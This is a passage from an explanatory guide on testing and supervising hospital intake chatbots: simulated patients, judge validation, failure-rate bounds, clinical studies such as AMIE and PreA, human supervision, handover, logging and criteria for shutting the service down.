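PIORS-Nurse learned from conversations with these simulated patients, and Bao and colleagues then tested it on the same simulator. The patients therefore talked the same way in the test as in training, although their records were new. During training, a model can learn how the simulator words a vague complaint, which questions make it release more of the record, and how readily it accepts a department. This knowledge raises the test score without helping a real patient.

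The ablated nurse had the same advantage, because Bao and colleagues used the same patient simulator to generate its training conversations. The comparison between the two fine-tuned nurses is therefore fair in this respect. GPT-4o had no such practice, so PIORS-Nurse's lead of more than ten percentage points over it is more doubtful.

A better test would use a different model to play the patients, with profiles that somebody else wrote and records from another hospital. If the score dropped sharply, that would mean the agent had partly learned how the original simulator behaves.

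### Do simulated patients predict real ones?

The best medical evidence suggests that tests without real users don't reliably predict how a model will perform with them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. The participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Most had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

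Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated patients in place of people.

| | Model given the full scenario | Simulated patients using the models | People using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. The simulated patients did better than the people and were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

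The simulation couldn't even reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. The slope between simulated and human scores would have been 1 if they had risen together point for point. It was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 people had left out important information in their first message, which explains some of the trouble. Only seven of those 16 added more symptoms later. An intake agent should do better, because it asks questions instead of waiting for the patient to volunteer the facts. It also doesn't leave the patient to choose among several suggested conditions. The gap between simulated and real patients may therefore be smaller in intake, but it may not disappear. The models in this experiment date from 2024.

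Newer models show a similar gap in customer service. Zhou and colleagues found that the same agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded with 63.6 percent of people but with up to 77.8 percent of simulated customers. GPT-4o, playing the customer, sent short messages in 1 percent of its turns and was polite in 49 percent, compared with 29 and 15 percent for people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Prompting one model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more realistic but made it less human-like overall. Zhou and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to clinical conversations.

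Recent medical validations mostly test only whether the simulated patient sticks to the facts. In *VeriSim* (2026), human evaluators found no invented symptoms or contradicted facts in 93.3 percent of conversations. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) reports that a model judge rated 96.6 percent of 8,210 medical statements as accurate. These checks are necessary because invented symptoms would invalidate the test, but a simulated patient can match the record and still be much easier to interview than a real one. Comparisons with real patients are rare. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses people who play patients for medical training as its reference because privacy rules make real conversations hard to obtain.

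Simulated patients are therefore much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If the agent tells one of them to skip her insulin, we know it can make that mistake, but if it never does, the simulated patients may just have been too polite to trigger it. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard cases to see whether the conclusions hold. A hospital could ask volunteers, including some older people and some who rarely use chatbots, to act out a hundred of the scripts on their own phones.

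### Run whole conversations

Checking single replies isn't enough, because models often get worse as a conversation goes on. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first posted in May 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems. Performance was an average of 39 percent lower when the models got the information over several messages than when they got the same information all at once.

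Most of that loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs were only about 16 percent worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. A hospital should therefore run each simulated patient conversation several times. Models also tended to answer too early, build on earlier mistakes and overlook details from the middle of the conversation, where a patient is likely to mention an allergy.

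Laban's team repeated the test on newer models in early 2026 and found that the drop had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports drops of up to about 30 percent when users change what they want partway through, as a patient who contradicts herself does. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and found at least one that kept nearly all its performance, so a hospital has to test the model it plans to use.

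Intake may suffer less than these tasks because most of its facts don't depend on each other. One new detail can change the whole answer to a maths problem, but learning that a patient is allergic to penicillin doesn't change when their headache began. Laban and colleagues also found that repeating all the earlier information at every turn improved results by 15 to 20 percent, while warning the model in the prompt that details would arrive gradually added only about 1 percent. Symptio does something similar to that repetition by giving the model an up-to-date record at each turn.

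In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) found that models' answers to real patients' questions got worse over the course of a conversation. They had five models answer each patient's questions in order, using 238 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer the public. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. After a wrong answer, another wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model.

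The test may account for some of this. Later questions may be harder, and the patients wrote them in reply to a physician, not to the model. An intake test with prewritten replies would have the same problem, so the simulated patient has to respond to what the agent said.

The test should use the same model, prompts and turn limit as the live system. The software should save the agent's chosen actions, its drafts, the replies the patient saw and the finished record. The hospital should then repeat the test, switching off one control at a time. If removing the guardrail agent doesn't increase the number of replies with advice, either the intake agent rarely gives advice or the patients aren't pressing hard enough for it.

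### Score them, and check the judge

A program can check much of this, including whether any fields are empty, which department was chosen and whether the emergency message appeared at the right turn. Deciding whether a sentence amounts to advice takes judgement, and a hospital with thousands of transcripts will probably want a language model to do it.

Model judges can be too generous. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than its users did, and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. However, it was slightly too strict about whether the task was complete. *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research in which model judges' realism scores for simulated patients moved in the opposite direction to experts' ratings.

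A judge that is accurate on average can also be unreliable on the cases that matter. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* measures agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge and the human annotators reached 0.78 across all medical facts but only 0.24 on facts the researchers deliberately altered. The annotators also agreed less with each other on the altered facts, so some of the difficulty lay in the task.

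The choice of statistic can also hide errors. Yang and colleagues tested small judge models on psychiatric conversations against ratings from three experts. Before training, the judges' average agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalizes small disagreements only lightly, but they gave exactly the same score as the experts only 36 percent of the time. Training on expert-approved judgements raised exact agreement to 79 percent. That figure may be optimistic, because the researchers kept only cases on which all three experts agreed.

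For intake, it is safer to ask the judge a yes-or-no question about each failure than to ask for a score from 1 to 5. A hospital can check the judge in four steps:

1. Choose a few hundred transcripts, with at least 50 real failures for each goal if the tests have produced that many. Clinicians can write extra ones, but these may be easier to spot.
2. Have two clinicians label them independently, without seeing the judge's answers. A third settles disagreements.
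3. For each goal, calculate what share of the failures the judge caught and what share of the clean conversations it wrongly flagged. Compare its errors with the disagreements between the clinicians.
4. Repeat the check after any change to the judge's model or prompt.

A good language model judge can agree with human evaluators almost as well as they agree with each other. In *VeriSim*, two human evaluators rated how well the simulated patients showed their assigned communication problems. The kappa was 0.83 between the two humans and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.5 and the humans.

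### Read the failures

Clinicians should read every conversation that the judge marks as a failure and a random sample of those it passes. Some of the failures will not be the agent's fault, because the simulated patient invented a symptom or the judge misread a sentence.

When the failure is real, the log should show where it began, because different causes need different repairs and a failure rate alone can't distinguish them. Suppose the agent said goodbye to the patient with the swelling tongue. The emergency check may not have run after the department recommendation, or it may have run and missed the symptom. It may also have raised an alert, and the guardrail agent may then have deleted the emergency message as forbidden advice.

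The hospital should rerun the failed conversations after every later change to the system. But it needs new patients to measure the new failure rate, because the builder has just adjusted the agent to handle the old ones.

### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose the agent gets through $n$ conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

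$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 60 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 5 percent, and after 300 it could be as high as 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, or about 4,750 if there is one failure. The rule applies to live studies too, including Google's study of AMIE with real patients, in which no supervisor had to stop a conversation for safety.

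The rule assumes that the scoring catches every failure. If the judge catches only a share $c$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(cn)$. For example, if a judge that catches 60 percent of failures finds none in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 600.

It also assumes that the conversations are independent. Running ten scripts 300 times each produces 3,000 transcripts but covers only ten patients. The uniform results in the simulation by Bean and colleagues show that a repeat can add little information. Repeats help find inconsistent behaviour, but the hospital needs many different patients to estimate a rate.

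Only conversations that give the agent a chance to fail should count towards $n$. If 2 percent of 3,000 patients have an emergency, just 60 conversations test the emergency check. An agent that handles all 60 correctly could still miss one emergency in 20.

### A scorecard

The results fit in a short table with a row for each goal. The figures below are invented and describe a test of 600 patients. In 150 conversations the patient mentions an emergency, and in 300 the patient asks for a diagnosis or treatment advice. The department and history rows leave out the emergency patients because their interviews should stop early.

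| Goal | Failures | Conversations that tested it | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right department | 36 | 450 | 10% |
| Sufficient history | 27 | 450 | 8% |
| Emergencies passed on at once | 0 | 150 | 2% |
| No individualized advice | 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| Proper ending | 12 | 600 | 3% |

The emergency row shows no failures, but the agent could still be missing one emergency in 50. This hospital should probably test emergencies further first, even though the department row has far more failures, because a patient whose emergency is missed may die, while one sent to the wrong queue is delayed by an afternoon.

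Beneath the table, the hospital should list the number of unnecessary referrals to the emergency department, the judge's catch rate for each goal, and the results from human volunteers. It should also name the exact model and prompt version, because changing either one requires running the test again. Difficult patients are much more common in the test than in the clinic, so the percentages aren't forecasts of clinic results.

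The hospital should set a limit for each row before it sees the results, and the agent should have to meet all five.

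## Use with real patients under human supervision

Once an intake agent has passed its tests on simulated patients, a hospital can try it with real ones while a clinician is ready to step in. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, ran such a study from April to November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who each chatted with AMIE, the AI being tested, while a physician watched. The chats took place up to five days before the patient's urgent appointment at the hospital's primary care clinic.

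### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model without any medical fine-tuning. It went through five phases, each with its own prompt and logic:

1. **Intake.** AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History taking.** It asks about symptoms and relevant history, and chooses each question to fill gaps in what it knows or to follow up a possible diagnosis.
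3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks questions that help separate the possible diagnoses, then summarizes what it has heard and invites corrections.
4. **Assessment.** It tells the patient which diagnoses are possible and, if asked, what the doctor might do next.
5. **Wrap-up.** It answers questions until the patient ends the conversation.

The fourth phase goes beyond intake as defined here, because a list of possible diagnoses for one patient is individualized medical advice. Google's g-AMIE withheld such advice until a physician approved it, whereas patients in the Boston study read it immediately, with a disclaimer. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would have withheld a diagnosis from a worried patient, but it shows how live supervision works in a busy clinic.

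Seven internal medicine physicians shared the supervision. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervising physician watched without being visible. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- The patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with AMIE caused significant emotional distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
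- The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the physician talked to the patient on the same call and corrected any mistakes. A different doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary, then handled the appointment.

The researchers started with ten patients, then paused recruitment to read every transcript and check that the supervision was working. They found no reason to change the protocol. Ten conversations are enough to uncover a broken video link, but even though none of them was stopped, the true rate of stops could still be about 26 percent.

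### No stops in 100 conversations

The supervising physicians didn't stop any of the 100 conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 percent.

Even that bound combines results from two versions of the system. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, because their research servers lacked computing power and replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. Each model handled only about half of the conversations, so the upper bound for either one alone is about 6 percent.

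The patients were also easier cases than those at a hospital reception desk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant, had a mental health complaint or had more than one main complaint. Participants needed a computer, not just a phone, and had to speak English as their primary language. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. About half of the final participants were under 50, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60.

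Because the clinic had filtered out emergencies, the study hardly tested whether AMIE recognizes them, and the 3 percent bound doesn't cover such cases.

The filter also missed two of the 114 patients who began a session. One wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem, both of which the study excluded, but their charts listed different complaints. A hospital that keeps certain patients away from its intake agent therefore can't rely on the reason they gave when booking, and the agent has to keep checking for excluded topics during the conversation.

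The four stop criteria also concern danger and distress, not straying from the task, so AMIE could have gone off topic at length without triggering a stop. The closest evidence on staying on task comes from interviews with five of the supervising physicians, who praised AMIE's ability to bring unfocused accounts back to the important clinical details. Like the experts' views in PIORS, this is an impression that isn't supported by a count.

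The evidence on history-taking is better. Three physicians read each of the 98 transcripts from patients who also attended their appointment. The panel's combined rating was unfavourable for past medical history in two cases, for family history in four and for medicines in one.

### How often the physicians added or corrected something

On three occasions, the supervising physician addressed the patient during the chat or just after it. In one case, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient didn't have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

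Two of these three remarks were about emergencies, even though the clinic had already screened for them. This suggests that an operator who reduces human supervision should keep it longest for emergencies.

The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, and the count seems to be higher in the journal version. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one conversation, and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations. The made-up statement could well be the surgery date, and the journal version probably uses a broader definition of an addition.

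The difference matters to a hospital that wants to run an agent without a physician on the line. With three such conversations in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 8 percent, and with six it could be as high as 11.5 percent. Most of the additions may have been minor, but the patients would not have received them without supervision.

Live supervision also failed to prevent at least one problem. Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. AMIE's first seven suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, but its first suggestion was correct in only 56 percent. Patients may therefore read several wrong diagnoses, some of them frightening, even when the list includes the right one. An intake agent that names only a department avoids this problem.

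Schaekermann (2026) emphasizes relationships in Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved relationships. On safety, the researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

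### Randomized trials in hospitals

Wan, Huang and colleagues, who recorded the reception desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen, published an early randomized trial in 2024. They assigned 2,164 participants at one hospital either to nurses alone or to nurses working with a chatbot whose prompt contained information about that site. Patients in the chatbot group were more satisfied (3.91 against 3.39 out of 5), and questions and answers were repeated in 3.2 percent of their cases, against 14.4 percent with nurses alone. The main safeguard was the nurse, who was there to handle anything uncertain. The main outcomes were satisfaction, repetition, negative emotion and the quality of the answers, so we can't tell from the trial how often the chatbot went off task.

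A trial in western China, published by Tao and colleagues in January 2026, went further by having one group of patients use a chatbot called PreA without any help. A second group used it with staff support, and a third went straight to the specialist. The controls built into the conversation were its two stages and a prompt that patients, clinicians and hospital managers had helped design.

| | PreA alone | PreA with staff | No PreA |
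|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 691 | 689 | 689 |
| Average consultation with the specialist | 3.14 min | 3.17 min | 4.41 min |

PreA shortened the average consultation by 1.27 minutes. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading its report than the control report, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients found communication with the specialist easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5 with PreA alone and 3.44 without it.

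Specialists rated the usefulness of PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the control reports. The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so they were easy to improve on. A paper questionnaire in the waiting room might have closed much of the gap, but the trial didn't include one.

Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, since patients did equally well with and without staff support. The evidence is convincing for consultation time, where the figures rule out a difference of more than about 18 seconds, but it doesn't show that PreA is safe without staff. The primary and secondary outcomes were times, numbers of patients, and ratings by patients and doctors. They didn't include missed emergencies or replies that went beyond PreA's job, and a chatbot could occasionally miss a heart attack without changing the average consultation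 time.

This result is more relevant to ordinary hospitals than the Boston study's because of the patients involved. They sought care in 24 medical disciplines, 37 percent had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan, and 15 percent had no more than primary schooling.

Doctors don't seem to have copied PreA's reports. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes they wrote with PreA from those they wrote without it. This is reassuring because a doctor who copied a report might also copy errors in the patient's history into the record. However, the test looked for a general shift across many notes and could easily miss a few copied errors.

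Other hospital studies are smaller. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes a non-randomized study in which a chatbot called Spine-GPT produced more complete histories at a specialist clinic. In another study, 31 patients or carers gave a history to ChatGPT while they waited in a children's emergency department. Clinicians liked the summaries but noticed that details about earlier visits were missing.

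Sorin and Klang point out that these studies, including the PreA trial, don't show whether AI helps clinicians identify the patient's main complaint more accurately. They propose measuring this directly as the share of patients whose main symptoms or concerns are missing or wrong after intake. Researchers would ask each patient separately before intake what they wanted to discuss, then look for those concerns in the conversation and the summary. A hospital could do this with a few hundred patients. If a concern was missing from the summary, the comparison would also show whether the agent never asked about it or the patient mentioned it and the agent left it out.

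### The Duke Cancer Institute rollout

Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is expanding its use of an AI voice agent to all eight of its locations in North Carolina. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

This figure shows that the agent changed where calls go. Suppose 60 of every 100 calls used to go straight to a nurse and about 20 do now. Many of the other 40 callers may have wanted to move an appointment, in which case the agent spared the nurses a lot of unnecessary work. But one of them may have been a chemotherapy patient with a slight fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection. The reduction alone doesn't show whether the agent got that caller to a nurse in time. An agent that missed more emergencies would send fewer calls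 to nurses and look better on this measure.

The word "directly" also allows for calls that reach a nurse after the agent has collected some information, so the nurses' total workload may have fallen by less than two-thirds.

To judge safety, nurses would need to listen to a random sample of the calls that no longer go straight to them and mark which ones should have done so. The institute could also measure how long urgent callers wait for a nurse, and compare the number of emergency visits in the days after a call with the number before the pilot.

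### How closely to watch

An operator can have staff watch conversations live, review each one before anybody acts on it, or read only a sample.

| Arrangement | What staff can still prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live watching | Harm during the conversation | Takes a clinician's time for every patient |
| Review before action | A visit to the wrong department, or a doctor relying on a bad record | Comes after the patient has read every reply |
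| Sampling | Repeats of a failure with later patients | Slow to find rare failures |

Live watching takes too much staff time to continue for long. At three and a half minutes per interview, watching 1,000 patients a day one at a time would take 58 hours of staff time a day. The net saving that Tao and colleagues measured would save specialists only about 18 of those hours. One person could watch several chats at once, but would be slower to notice a problem in any of them.

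Supervising is also tedious when almost nothing goes wrong, and the Boston supervisors described their role as mostly observational. A hospital could occasionally add a simulated emergency to the queue and measure how quickly the supervisor reacts.

Some services check replies shortly after patients receive them. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, where a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. This may work well for a health question that can wait, but in a three-and-a-half-minute intake interview, the rating could arrive long after the patient has left the chat.

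Review before action suits department guidance better, because a nurse can confirm the department before the patient travels or joins a queue. But the software has to enforce the review. In the Boston survey, clinicians said in 16 of 60 cases that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. If a hospital relies on the doctor to catch mistakes, more than a quarter of its patients might get no check. The software could mark each recommendation as provisional until a named nurse confirms it.

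The reviewer also needs enough time. The specialists who used PreA read its report in about fifteen seconds, which is long enough to use a summary but not to check it against the conversation. Showing the patient's own words beside the allergies, medicines and chosen department would help a reviewer check those entries quickly.

Reading a random sample of conversations takes little staff time but is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 patients a day and 1 in 500 conversations contains a dangerous reply, so that two patients a day receive one. If staff read a random 5 percent of conversations, they will find a dangerous reply about every ten days, by which time roughly 20 patients will have received one. Staff should therefore also read every conversation with a warning sign, such as a guardrail edit, a patient who left halfway or an unusually short history. They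 still need the random sample to find failures that produce no warning sign.

A sensible plan is for staff to watch the agent live for the first few hundred patients, then review its actions before they take effect, and check only a sample after a long run of good results. If the model or prompt changes, supervision should go back at least one step. Someone has to be on duty throughout to answer emergency alerts.

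### When to hand over to a person

The agent should hand over to a human immediately in an emergency, or if the patient mentions self-harm or asks for a person. It should also hand over if the patient belongs to a group the hospital has excluded, or if two rephrased questions haven't cleared up a misunderstanding.

Persistent worry is another good reason to bring in a member of staff. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, 86 patients received information before a CT scan from either a chatbot or a doctor. Both groups found the information about equally clear, but patients rated the doctor higher for easing their concerns, 8.30 against 6.46 out of 10. A nurse may likewise help a frightened intake patient more than another well-written reply would.

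The software must be able to hand a patient over to staff before the interview ends. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who comes in about a rash, then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. The software should alert the triage clinician before the agent asks anything more about the rash. Patients should also be able to reach staff directly, without finishing the chat or approving its summary. While they wait, they should have a way to report that they feel worse.

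A handover comes too late if the patient mentions the breathlessness only at the end, so the agent should ask about other concerns before going into detail about the rash. The wording of that question may matter. Sorin and Klang cite a study in which family physicians asked whether there was "something else" the patient wanted to discuss. They left fewer concerns unaddressed than at their earlier visits, and the visits didn't take longer.

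The hospital has to decide who receives each alert and how quickly that person must respond. For example, if the triage nurse doesn't acknowledge an emergency alert within a minute, the software could alert the emergency department and show the patient a phone number. It should show the patient the fixed emergency message immediately, whether or not the nurse has responded.

Staff need a way to reach patients who are at home. In Boston, the supervising physician was already on a video call with the patient and could speak to them directly. An ordinary text chat has no such link, and a patient who faints can't reply. The agent should therefore ask for a phone number and location at the start, so that staff can call the patient or send an ambulance.

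The person who takes over should see the incomplete record, the reason for the alert and the patient's exact words. A nurse who has to scroll through nine turns to find the word "breathless" loses time when the patient may need urgent care.

### What to log

A useful log lets staff reconstruct what happened to one patient and count failures across thousands. For each conversation, it should add the following to what the software already saved during testing:

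- the version of the model and every prompt
- each alert, when it went out, and who responded and when
- each change that a member of staff made, and why
- the recommended department and the one that finally treated the patient

Staff need agreed categories for recording their interventions. The Boston study's counts of three and six show how much the number can depend on the definition. "Stopped the conversation", "corrected a false statement" and "added missing information" should be separate entries, and the last two need a rating of how serious the problem was. Otherwise, a rise in corrections might only mean that one physician talks more than another.

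Some failures show up only later. The Boston researchers checked each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit to establish the final diagnosis. A hospital could do the same for a random sample of patients and for everyone who came to the emergency department within a few days of using the agent. This is the best way to find emergencies that both the agent and the reviewer missed.

Such a log contains a lot of private information. Sorin and Klang recommend telling patients who can read the conversation and how long the hospital keeps it. They also recommend restricting access to authorized staff and asking for separate consent before using identifiable records to train a model.

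### When to stop the service

The Boston criteria were for stopping a single conversation. An operator also needs criteria for switching off the whole service, and needs to write them before launch, while nobody has a reason to defend keeping it running.

The service should stop immediately for events such as a missed emergency, serious harm that the agent may have caused, a failure of the alert system, or a shift with nobody available to answer alerts. It can restart once staff have found and fixed the cause and rerun the relevant tests.

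Less serious failures need a numerical limit, because a few will occur by chance. Suppose the hospital accepts individualized advice in 1 percent of conversations and reads a random 300 each week. It should expect to find about three such conversations a week. If it stops the service whenever it finds eight or more, it will mistakenly stop a service that is still at 1 percent in only about one week in a hundred. If the rate rises to 3 percent, the hospital will detect the change in the first week about two times in three, and within two weeks about nine times in ten.

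A lower limit would trigger a response sooner but cause more needless interruptions. This kind of rule is unsuitable for emergencies because it would allow eight missed heart attacks before triggering a response.

The hospital also has to be able to manage without the agent. If it reassigns its triage nurses because the agent answers most of the calls, switching the agent off could leave patients with nobody to talk to, so managers may hesitate to switch it off even after a serious failure. The hospital should keep enough trained staff to reopen the old reception desk or phone line on the same day, and should practise doing this in advance.
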